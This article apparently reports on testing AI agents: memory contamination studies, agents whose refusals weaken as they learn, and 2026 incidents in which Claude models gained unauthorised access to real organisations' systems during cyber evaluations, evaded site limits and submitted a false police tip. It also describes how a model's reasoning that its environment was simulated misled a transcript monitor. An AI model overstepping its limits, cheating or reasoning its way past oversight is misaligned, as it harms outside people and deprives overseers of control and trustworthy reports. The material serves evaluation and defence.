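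An exported copy allows this kind of separation because the scanner and the baseline are on another machine. The team can also use the copy to start a test agent. The main objection is that the copy may contain many secrets. The backup in version 2.7 of SlowMist's guide includes the credentials folder, the settings file and the transcripts folder, all of which OpenClaw advises keeping out of the workspace's repository. *ASTELD* (2026) notes that the settings file can contain passwords and access keys in plain text, and OpenClaw's *Secrets and storage* warns that transcripts can contain private messages and tool output. ClawHub's automated review marked huamu668's copy of the guide as suspicious, partly because of these backups.

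SlowMist replies that the backup is optional and that the owner can have the agent encrypt it first. Encryption protects the files if somebody breaks into the repository, but a machine that scans them needs the key.

Leaving out the credentials folder helps, but passwords also end up in the agent's memory. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* has 20 test tasks in which a user makes a legitimate request, such as to read a project's settings and save the key findings for later. The agent saves the passwords along with everything else. A rule that excludes files by name won't catch a password in MEMORY.md. SlowMist's audit searches the workspace for secrets before it makes the backup, but under the guide, a match doesn't stop the upload. Adding that condition would be simple. If a password has already been uploaded, the owner needs to replace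 it, because deleting it from the current file leaves it in Git's history.

For routine checks, a team can avoid most of this by calculating the hashes on the agent's machine and exporting only those. The baseline is then out of the agent's reach, and no readable text leaves the machine. A compromised machine could still resend yesterday's hashes. If OpenClaw runs in a virtual machine, the host can read its disk from outside and calculate the hashes without involving the agent.

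Hashes can't be used to repair the damage, however. After a compromise, IMDA advises restoring the agent's environment to a known-good state, which may include rolling back its long-term memory. That requires a full copy made before the change, which the owner has to protect as carefully as the passwords inside it.

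## Testing an agent with the memory it has built up

Testers can load an agent's memory into a test copy and send it requests. This shows whether the agent will act on a suspicious line in its memory, and can also reveal harm from memories that look innocent one by one. Suppose the assistant at a medical practice keeps accurate notes on one patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, without any attack on the agent, it includes those notes in a reply to another diabetic patient who asks about medication.

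*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls this temporal memory contamination and measures how it grows as an agent's memory fills with ordinary work.

### Fixed probes on a growing memory

The obvious method, counting violations over time, can confuse changes in the agent with changes in its work. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tried it on the mailbox of an employee at the energy company Enron, with 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001. Violations increased as the company neared collapse, but they also increased for an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more frequent and more sensitive. Laurenzo's audit of Claude Code had a similar problem, since the work changed along with the agent.

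To solve this, they kept the requests fixed and varied only the memory. At checkpoints 200 interactions apart, they reset the agent, replayed the first part of its history to build up its memory, and gave it the same 40 requests, called probes. During the probes, the agent could read its memory but not add to it, so no probe affected the next.

Each probe also went to the same model with no memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues call a violation memory-induced if the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without memory is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved.

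One study tested office assistants on two synthetic histories of about 4,000 interactions each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar, and on real Enron mailboxes. The assistants used eight memory designs, from a short list of recent messages to a tree of summaries. In one failure, the registrar's assistant told a student, Michael Johnson, that his graduation was conditionally approved, reusing a reply it had written to Michelle Johnston.

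A second experiment used OpenClaw and a similar agent, SecLaw. For each of 20 probes, the memory held a note on how to carry out a developer's task, such as checking that a service was running. The researchers then added as many as 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated conversations. They had planted unique strings in place of passwords, so a text search could detect a leak in the agent's answer, its files or its tool calls.

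| Agent | Memory-induced violations |
|---|---|
| Office assistants that search their whole memory, synthetic histories | Rose to about 30–50% of probes |
| Office assistant that sees only recent messages, synthetic histories | Stayed flat, often at 10–20% |
| Office assistants, Enron mailboxes | Rose, but only to about 5–15% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | Rose to 10% |
| SecLaw with GPT-5.4 | Rose to 30% |

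In the second experiment, the rate rose with memory in all seven combinations of model and platform, most with Claude Haiku 4.5 and least with Claude Opus 4.6. None of the agents pointed out the unsafe behaviour. The gap between OpenClaw and SecLaw is only four of the 20 probes and could be due to chance.

These percentages don't measure how often deployed agents fail, because the office probes came from requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot run. If the pilot used a full memory, this selection alone could make the curve rise. However, a random set of requests, which avoids this selection effect, showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

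The model that judged the office assistants' answers was also too strict. *Remembering More, Risking More* reports a check of 855 pairs of answers, in which a human reviewer agreed with 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had attributed to memory, and with only 29% of those for the registrar. The reviewer found none that the judge had missed, so the true rates may be about half those reported.

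Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise every point on the curve equally and so can't create a trend, but one kind probably becomes more common as the memory grows. In these errors, the judge mistook a person's own data for somebody else's, which can happen only when the memory contains such data. The better evidence for the trend comes from the Enron mailboxes, where the judge correctly judged 98.9% of the answers given with memory, and from OpenClaw and SecLaw, where the researchers needed no judge.

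### Shuffling the history, and predicting failures from what the agent retrieves

Violations might rise because the memory contains more or because of the order of the interactions. To separate these causes, Al-Tawaha and colleagues rebuilt the office memories from the same interactions, shuffling first blocks of 50 and then individual interactions. Violations still trended upward after both shuffles. The tree of summaries did much better after the full shuffle, so order matters for some designs, but the main cause was the accumulated content.

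This makes a copy of the memory more useful for testing, because the copy contains the content even if nobody recorded the exact history.

The design of the memory also affects safety. Agents that searched everything by similarity became less safe fastest, because a request could bring up old material from an unrelated case. Summaries can also add errors. In one example, an agent had summarized payments of £15,000 and £25,000 to two employees as a range, then promised a third employee £20,000. The evidence that summaries generally make agents less safe is weaker, because one of the designs that the study cites for this mostly retrieved original text, according to its own logs.

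A memory can't cause a violation until the agent retrieves it, so a monitor can check the retrieved memories before the agent answers. The monitor in the study compares the people and facts in the request with those in each memory, and also uses the memories' age and similarity scores. If it predicts a violation, the system can remove the suspect memories, answer without memory or ask for verification.

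The monitor caught 97.0% of violations in the medical history and 98.4% in the registrar's. But going by the reported scores, only about 54% and 40% of its alarms, respectively, were correct, meaning that the overly strict judge agreed with them. In ordinary use, where violations are rarer, a much larger share of alarms would be false. For example, if 30% of the medical test cases were violations, the monitor raised an alarm on about 35% of the safe ones. With the same error rates and a violation in only 1% of requests, about 97% of alarms would be false.

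That is too many to use the monitor for blocking answers, but it could still save money in a recurring test. A team could run the monitor on thousands of past requests with the current memory, then run the agent only on the requests it flags.

### Agents that become less safe as they learn

Some agents store lessons from their own work, such as a strategy that solved a task. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that this can weaken a model's refusals even though the model stays the same. They had a coding agent work through a set of ordinary programming tasks three times and save its strategies. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had these strategies and 54.4% with them in its context. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

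They also gave seven leading models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with the rating each action had received. The models often copied highly rated actions, such as giving a refund nobody had asked for. On average, 71.8% of their actions were unsafe, compared with none when they had no memory. Telling them to treat memories only as references reduced this to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the records by hand to include a tempting shortcut, so the results show that memories can mislead the models but don't measure how often real ones do.

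Longer prompts can also affect a model's behaviour, whatever they contain. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested for this by replacing the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The agents had learned only from harmless tasks. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks they carried out:

| Model | Before learning | With lessons | With extra text of the same length |
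|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Household tasks gave similar results. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the lessons, which were about how to get things done, made the agents more inclined to act than to refuse. Tests every 20 steps showed no recovery. Adding memories of refusals limited the damage, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

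In the OpenClaw experiment, by contrast, unrelated conversations were enough to increase leaks. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that a long memory draws the model's attention away from its safety instructions. Zhao and colleagues' agents retrieved only three lessons at a time, far less than 20,000 tokens, so both explanations could be right. Filling OpenClaw's memory with text about gardening, for example, would help show whether the subject of the conversations matters.

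*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, ran the test with past cases and ratings again on 11 newer models. Most of Shao's co-authors worked at the same laboratory, so this is not an independent replication. Memory made ten of the models less safe. Averaged over the four fields, GPT-5.2's unsafe rate rose from 10% to 62.5% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 12.5% to 77.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at zero. This time, the other ten models were already unsafe in 40–80% of the sales cases without memory, so a team that tested only with memory would have blamed it for those failures too.

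Other studies found smaller or mixed effects. In *TAME*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) froze an agent's memory after each stage of learning and tested the agent on safety, privacy, truthfulness and similar qualities. With one learning method, GPT-5.2's score on tool use fell from 75.8% to 58.1%, but its score on code hardly changed. With another, Qwen3-32B's score in science improved.

The Shanghai report also includes a case where OpenClaw became slightly safer. OpenClaw agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and some rewrote SOUL.md, the file that describes their character. When four models used one of the rewritten files, each followed between one and six fewer of 30 planted instructions than before. This is probably because many popular posts on the forum were about security. What an agent learns depends on what it encounters, so a team can't assume that its own agent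 will change the way the average agent does.

In *The Memory Trap* (2026), which mostly tests one family of models, a user's request to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up later led agents to skip checks on high-stakes tasks. More capable models are not necessarily more resistant to the influence of memory. On a coding benchmark, stronger Claude Sonnet and Opus models cheated more when they had memory.

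### A weekly test on copies of the memory

Al-Tawaha and colleagues built each memory from a recorded history. A team with a deployed agent can instead copy the agent's actual memory and test the agent with that copy every week.

1. Copy the agent's memory, including any search index, along with its instructions, skills and settings. Record the model and harness versions. In the Shanghai experiments, OpenClaw stored what it learned in six forms, including log files and changes to code, so copying MEMORY.md alone would miss some of it.
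2. Load the copy into an isolated agent. Replace live tools with stand-ins and real passwords with unique fake ones, so that a text search can find leaks.
3. Run the same probes every week with memory writing switched off. If the agent keeps its memory in ordinary files, restore them after each probe.
4. Run the probes again with an empty memory and everything else unchanged. The operating rules should stay, because removing them could make the agent less safe for a different reason.
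5. Store the result of each probe and the difference between the two violation rates.
6. Discard the copy after investigating any new failures, because it contains private data.

The following numbers are invented. A shop runs 40 probes five times each, or 200 runs with memory and 200 without, on four weekly copies of its agent:

| Week | Violations with memory | Violations with empty memory | Difference |
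|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 (3%) | 4 (2%) | 1 point |
| 2 | 8 (4%) | 4 (2%) | 2 points |
| 3 | 18 (9%) | 14 (7%) | 2 points |
| 4 | 44 (22%) | 14 (7%) | 15 points |

In week 3, both rates rise by five points, so the cause is probably something the two runs share, such as an update to the model. In week 4, only the rate with memory rises. The difference between the two rates has grown by 13 points. That is about three times the standard error of the increase, which is 4.4 points if the runs are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the individual results, most of the new violations are unauthorised refunds. The team compares the last two copies and finds a new line that exempts refunds under $500 from confirmation.

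Subtracting one rate from the other also removes some noise. If an agent fails 7% of runs at random, with or without memory, only the run with memory will fail in about 6.5% of pairs, and only the run without it will fail in about another 6.5%. Counting only the first kind of pair would make a harmless memory look dangerous. But the subtraction can hide a memory that prevents one failure and causes another, so the team also needs the results for each probe.

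The team can confirm that the line about refunds is responsible by removing it from the copy and running the failed probes again. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method, mainly for memories planted by attackers. It restores the agent to the moment before an action, has a model rewrite one memory to take out the suspected instruction, and lets the agent continue once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one. In the paper's example, an agent that books flights retrieves five memories. The one that looks most suspicious is harmless, but a routine-looking one makes the agent send the payment details to an attacker. Testing every memory this way takes one extra run for each, which is practical after an alarm but usually too slow while a customer waits.

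### What a series of snapshots can miss

Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that no single snapshot can capture the safety of an agent with memory, because its behaviour depends on what it later accumulates. Their own method consists of snapshots, but a series of them shows a trend, which answers the objection for gradual changes in how the agent uses its memory.

Sudden changes are harder to catch. Shao and colleagues followed a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It seemed stable until the test at round 60, when its safety collapsed. Since the previous test, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds please customers. The study covered one simulated agent and used ten test questions, but it shows how an agent could pass a weekly test the day before it learns a harmful lesson. A team can catch such changes sooner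 by also testing whenever the agent saves a new rule or skill.

The probes may also fail to bring up a dangerous memory. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, with malicious tasks included in the agents' practice. All 21 saved unsafe skills, but only 19 retrieved them later and 15 caused harm in a new session. A copy that passes every probe can therefore contain an unsafe skill, so a file scan is still useful.

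Because memory writing is off, the probes also don't show what the agent will learn next. To test that, a team can have a second copy work through a fixed sequence of tasks with writing on, then probe it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes including restarts, conflicting information, withdrawn permissions and rollbacks in such sequences.

The same kind of test can check whether a repair worked. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stopping a harmful action from removing its cause. If the shop deletes the line about refunds, the agent may still have a skill or summary based on it, and may write the line again. Testing the repaired copy immediately, and again after it has done more work, would help reveal either problem.

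When a company runs many agents, they build up different memories. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), which studied ability rather than safety, found that average performance could improve while a few agents became much worse. A test of one customer's agent is therefore weak evidence about another's, and a company that can't test every agent should report the worst results as well as the average.

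### What a loaded copy leaves out

A copy of an agent's memory doesn't include the files, services and web pages that the memory refers to. For example, the memory may contain a note to read a settings file before checking a service. If that file is missing from the test environment, the agent stops early, leaks nothing and passes the probe. Stand-in tools need to return realistic results for everything the memory mentions. Even then, they may not reproduce a slow server or a changed web page that would have led the deployed agent to try something else.

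A test can reveal a leak from one customer to another only if the copied memory contains both customers' records, but the team may not have permission to use those records. It can replace the names and details with invented ones, but random replacements may remove the cause of the failure. If Michael Johnson and Michelle Johnston become Peter Smith and Anna Lopez, the agent is less likely to confuse them. The replacements should keep similar names similar and preserve family relationships and shared conditions. The copy will still lack data held in a company database or another agent's memory unless the team copies that too.

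Ongoing tasks are also hard to reproduce. The deployed agent may be halfway through deleting old files, waiting for a manager's approval or about to run a scheduled job. A loaded copy usually starts a new session, without the current conversation or running processes. The copy might refuse a probe's request to delete a folder, even though the deployed agent would delete it when forty steps into a clean-up. An agent that remembers months of work but finds an empty inbox may also recognise that it is in a test. Adding some saved conversations, cut off just before a risky step, would make the probes more realistic if the team also restores the files and tool results from that moment.

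## Evaluation runs that acted on real systems

Developers usually test an agent in an isolated environment so that its actions don't affect anyone outside. In July 2026 Anthropic found that some environments it had thought were isolated were connected to the internet, and that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during safety tests.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. Anthropic runs them before a release to measure how well a model can hack, without the safeguards that would normally block such work. An outside partner, Irregular, ran the environments, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of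 a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models did not have to break out of the environments to reach the internet, and Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* on this point.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Earliest known incident, which Anthropic found only in August |
| April | Earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic found in July |
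| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its own models escaped a test environment and reached systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts reviewing its transcripts and stops all cyber evaluations |
| July 24 | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its findings |
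| September 9 | Anthropic publishes a fuller assessment, with a fourth incident |

### Transcripts that nobody had searched

Anthropic found the three incidents within about a day of starting to look. Some of the transcripts had existed since April, but nobody had searched them for signs of internet access. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. Users' complaints had exposed the faults in Claude Code, but nobody was going to complain about these incidents.

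Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The review in July covered 141,006 runs, six of which belonged to the three incidents. A random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 1% sample would have had a 6% chance. Four of the six runs belonged to the same incident, so a 10% sample would have had only a 10% chance of including the single run from each of the other two incidents. Even if the sample had included one of the six runs, the reviewer would have had to check whether the agent had reached the internet.

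Six runs in 141,006 is a poor measure of how often a model misbehaves when it has internet access, because the total covers many different evaluations. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a better guide. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise in which it deliberately gave seven models internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

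AISI also noticed the actions much sooner. They took place between July 25 and 28, and on the 28th AISI's security team saw unusual data leaving a test machine. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general network monitoring, which works even if nobody reads a transcript.

### From 141,000 transcripts to 481 million

The July review was fast partly because Anthropic had an AI agent search for the relevant transcripts. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including the run behind the January incident. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that is investigating the incidents. A team can guard against this kind of gap by starting from a complete list of runs, such as the model service's request log, and accounting for each one.

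Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. They came from its red team (the staff who attack its models to find weaknesses), many evaluations unrelated to hacking, reinforcement learning, subagent logs (records of agents that other agents start) and some other sources. These were mainly testing and training records, so the search isn't evidence about how Claude behaves for customers.

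A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of those searched. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. Scanning first makes the search practical, but Claude's review still has to be precise. If it wrongly escalated one harmless transcript in 1,000, people would have about 9,200 harmless transcripts to read.

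The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like before it began the search.

### When the model's reasoning misleads the monitor

An agent's own account of its actions can mislead a monitor that reads transcripts. Anthropic tested one of its existing offline monitors, which review transcripts after the event, on the three incidents from July. In the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

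Removing the reasoning from the monitor's input doesn't work in every case. In the incident with an unreleased research model, the monitor raised a flag only because the model's reasoning described the harm, and it raised none when given only the tool calls and results. Running the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, would have caught both incidents.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed their targets were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. It had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly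 to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

Among the safeguards on released products, the software that checks actions in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking would have blocked all three incidents, but also the legitimate exercise, because the task description alone triggers them. A cyber evaluation therefore needs a monitor that allows hacking within the exercise and blocks it elsewhere.

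### Forms, tokens and a false police tip

The September search was for severe incidents, but less severe ones kept turning up in tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data, or evaded limits on its web-fetching tool. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic considers the impact minimal.

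In one case, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip with made-up information. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. The site marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it.

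According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*, Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days after its submission, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that they had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them. The July review had begun five days after the submission, but it covered only cyber evaluations.

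Other cases began with faults in the test. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it expected another confirmation page and submitted the form several times. A test that depends on the agent recognising the last safe step will sometimes fail on an unfamiliar website. If the test software intercepts the submission, the agent's misjudgment does no damage.

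Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. An earlier suspension had covered only cyber evaluations and some other high-risk ones. The company has also begun to detect and block these actions automatically during most evaluations and internal use. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that the new tools blocked every reported case in tests. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the tests don't measure how many new kinds of action the tools would miss.

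More cases are likely to emerge. In late September, Anews relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents (*Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents*, 2026). That figure includes unsuccessful attempts and some tests in which people were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm.

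### Checks before and during a run

At the end of August, Anthropic published a set of practices that it follows itself and requires of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Four of them address specific failures in the incidents:

| Measure | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Verify the isolation before every evaluation | Neither company knew that the machines could reach the internet |
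| State in the prompt what is in and out of scope | The prompt said there was no internet access but set no limits on where to look |
| Check that the task is solvable | Agents that could not reach the intended target looked for another |
| Monitor the run while it happens | Runs continued for 10 to 34 hours, and nobody intervened |

A team can verify isolation by having a script on the test machine try to contact an outside server that the team controls, and canceling the run if the script connects. The script has to run on every machine the agent might reach, because an agent can get out through a second machine even if the one it starts on is isolated. The only permitted connection should be to the model's API, with the keys kept outside the environment, much as CI pipelines keep credentials separate from the agent. Anthropic also wants testers to have the model look for ways out before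 the run, under close supervision and without internet access.

Repeating the check matters because configurations change and mistakes in them seem to be common. Anthropic scanned recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, although none of these cases compromised an outside system.

Anthropic now also recommends that prompts give an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim that the model has no access. If the isolation fails, the instruction still applies, but a claim of no access becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat everything it finds as part of the exercise. Models differ in how far they respect such limits. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

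A team can check that a task is solvable by running a known solution first. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, which probably encouraged it to look beyond what was permitted. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed, so monitoring is still necessary even when a task is solvable.

During the run, Anthropic's new classifier looks for attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Reviewing transcripts afterwards can reveal that an agent sent an email or a false tip, but can't undo it.

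### What isolation costs

A closed environment is safer but less like the one in which people will use the agent. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, because a capable human attacker would have it and agents needed to download tools. Public benchmarks for web search normally run on the live internet too. Anthropic has dropped some of its public evaluations and now runs others offline, but an offline copy of the web won't contain pages that change, block visitors or require an unexpected confirmation.

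Isolation can also make a test more accurate, as it did when Liu and Han stopped coding agents from downloading published fixes. Its drawbacks are greatest when a test is meant to show how the agent treats real people and systems.

Anthropic faced this problem when it turned the incidents into a permanent test. It built a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated internet, with no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In all of these harmful runs, the model reasoned as if the situation were fake in some way, which was correct this time. Some models might behave better if they knew the targets were real, so the percentages aren't estimates of what would happen on the open internet. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised the percentages.

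The error can go in either direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even where the rates were wrong. OpenAI says test environments have to become more realistic as models improve, because newer models recognise tests more easily.

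An evaluation can use a setup between a sealed machine and the open internet. A second model can simulate the tools, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation, or the network can allow only listed addresses. AISI is building this kind of fine-grained control into its cyber exercises, and it now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It makes sense to run nightly evaluations in the closed version and reserve live access for occasional runs that somebody watches and can stop. The live runs would also show whether the closed test still predicts what the agent does with live access.

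## Comparing scores after the test itself has changed

Anthropic's move from live websites to offline copies made its evaluations safer, but it also changed the tests. Suppose a team makes the same move, and its old agent scored 80 on the live version while its new agent scores 74 on the offline one. The new agent may still be better, despite its lower score.

Five things can differ between two test dates: the agent, the harness, the computing environment (memory, processors, time limits and network access), the tasks and the grader. The team usually wants to measure the change in the agent. A new harness counts as a change in the agent if users get it too, and as a change in the test if only the testers use it.

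### Running the old agent on the new test

An overlap run separates a change in the agent from a change in the test. The team runs the old agent on the new test as well:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 80 | 72 |
| New agent | Not run | 74 |

The old agent loses 8 points only because the new test is harder. On the same test, the new agent scores 2 points more, so it is 2 points better, not 6 points worse:

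74 − 80 = (74 − 72) + (72 − 80) = 2 − 8 = −6.

The 2-point difference could still be due to chance. With 200 independent runs of each agent, its standard error is 4.4 points, so the team would need far more runs to be sure the difference is real.

If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the team can't measure the old agent's score of 72 on the new test. It can run the new agent on the old test instead, if the old test still works. Otherwise it needs a third agent that has taken both tests. Suppose an open-weight model, which the team can keep indefinitely, scored 70 on the old test and scores 63 on the new one. Subtracting the same 7 points from the old agent's 80 gives an estimate of 73, so the new agent would be about 1 point better. This estimate is valid only if the revision changed the old agent's score by as much as the open-weight model's.

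### METR's Time Horizon 1.1

METR, the evaluation organisation investigating Anthropic's incidents, had to relate old and new scores when it revised its best-known test in January 2026. The test measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

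where t is how long a task takes a skilled person, h is the agent's time horizon and β is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. This is a measure of ability, not safety.

METR (2026) describes two simultaneous changes. The set of tasks grew from 170 to 228, with 73 additions, 15 removals and 53 revisions. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. It then estimated the horizons of 14 models again. These are some of the results, in minutes:

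| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On the new test, Opus 4.5's estimated horizon is 1.5 times as long as GPT-5's. Comparing Opus 4.5's new estimate with GPT-5's old one would give a ratio of 2.3.

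To find out how much of the change came from the software, METR ran some models on the same tasks in both systems. For o3, this gives all four combinations:

| o3's horizon in minutes | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 | 116 |
| Inspect | 78 | 119 |

Switching to Inspect lowered the estimate by 17% on the old tasks, with significantly lower scores for o3, but made almost no difference on the new tasks. METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to chance, and the other models' results broadly support this. But the software's effect on o3 depends on which tasks are used to measure it, so a team that changes two things at once can't always assign each a fixed share of the change.

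Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. This is less reassuring than it seems, because those intervals account for the variation expected from a completely different set of tasks, and the old and new sets share 155 tasks.

The revision also made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, because estimates for older models went down and estimates for newer ones went up. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

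METR did not rerun all the models it needed for the trend since 2019. Some were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the software that lets them use tools. METR therefore used its old estimates for these three and its new estimates for later models. The combined trend has the same doubling time as before, 196 days, but it depends on the assumption that the new test would have left the three oldest estimates unchanged, although both GPT-4 estimates in the table fell by more than a third.

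METR planned ahead for two other models, o1-preview and a version of GPT-4, by running them on the new tasks before the models were withdrawn. It used the old software because it had not finished moving to Inspect.

In March 2026 the estimates changed again without any new runs. METR (2026) explains that the curve-fitting program had wrongly penalised steep curves, which lengthened the strongest models' horizons. Correcting this shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Scores can therefore also differ because the analysis that produced them changed, but this is easy to deal with if the team has kept the results of the individual runs.

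Comparisons between models' time horizons are less sensitive to such choices than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the ratio between two models' horizons.

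### How much computing resources alone can change a score

The same agent can score higher on the same tasks when it runs on a machine with more computing resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the public leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors.

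The cause was how Anthropic's servers enforced memory limits. A server can reserve memory for a task and stop the task only if it exceeds a higher limit. Anthropic had set both at the benchmark's recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's servers enforced memory limits less strictly.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six levels of resources, from the strict limit to no limit, and kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. It reports results for three of the levels:

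| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources prevented crashes but hardly affected the success rate, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the agents could now use methods that the strict limit had ruled out. In one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large collection of data-science packages, which under the strict limit uses up the memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

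The effect was smaller on the coding benchmark SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each run ten times. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the configurations are known to match.

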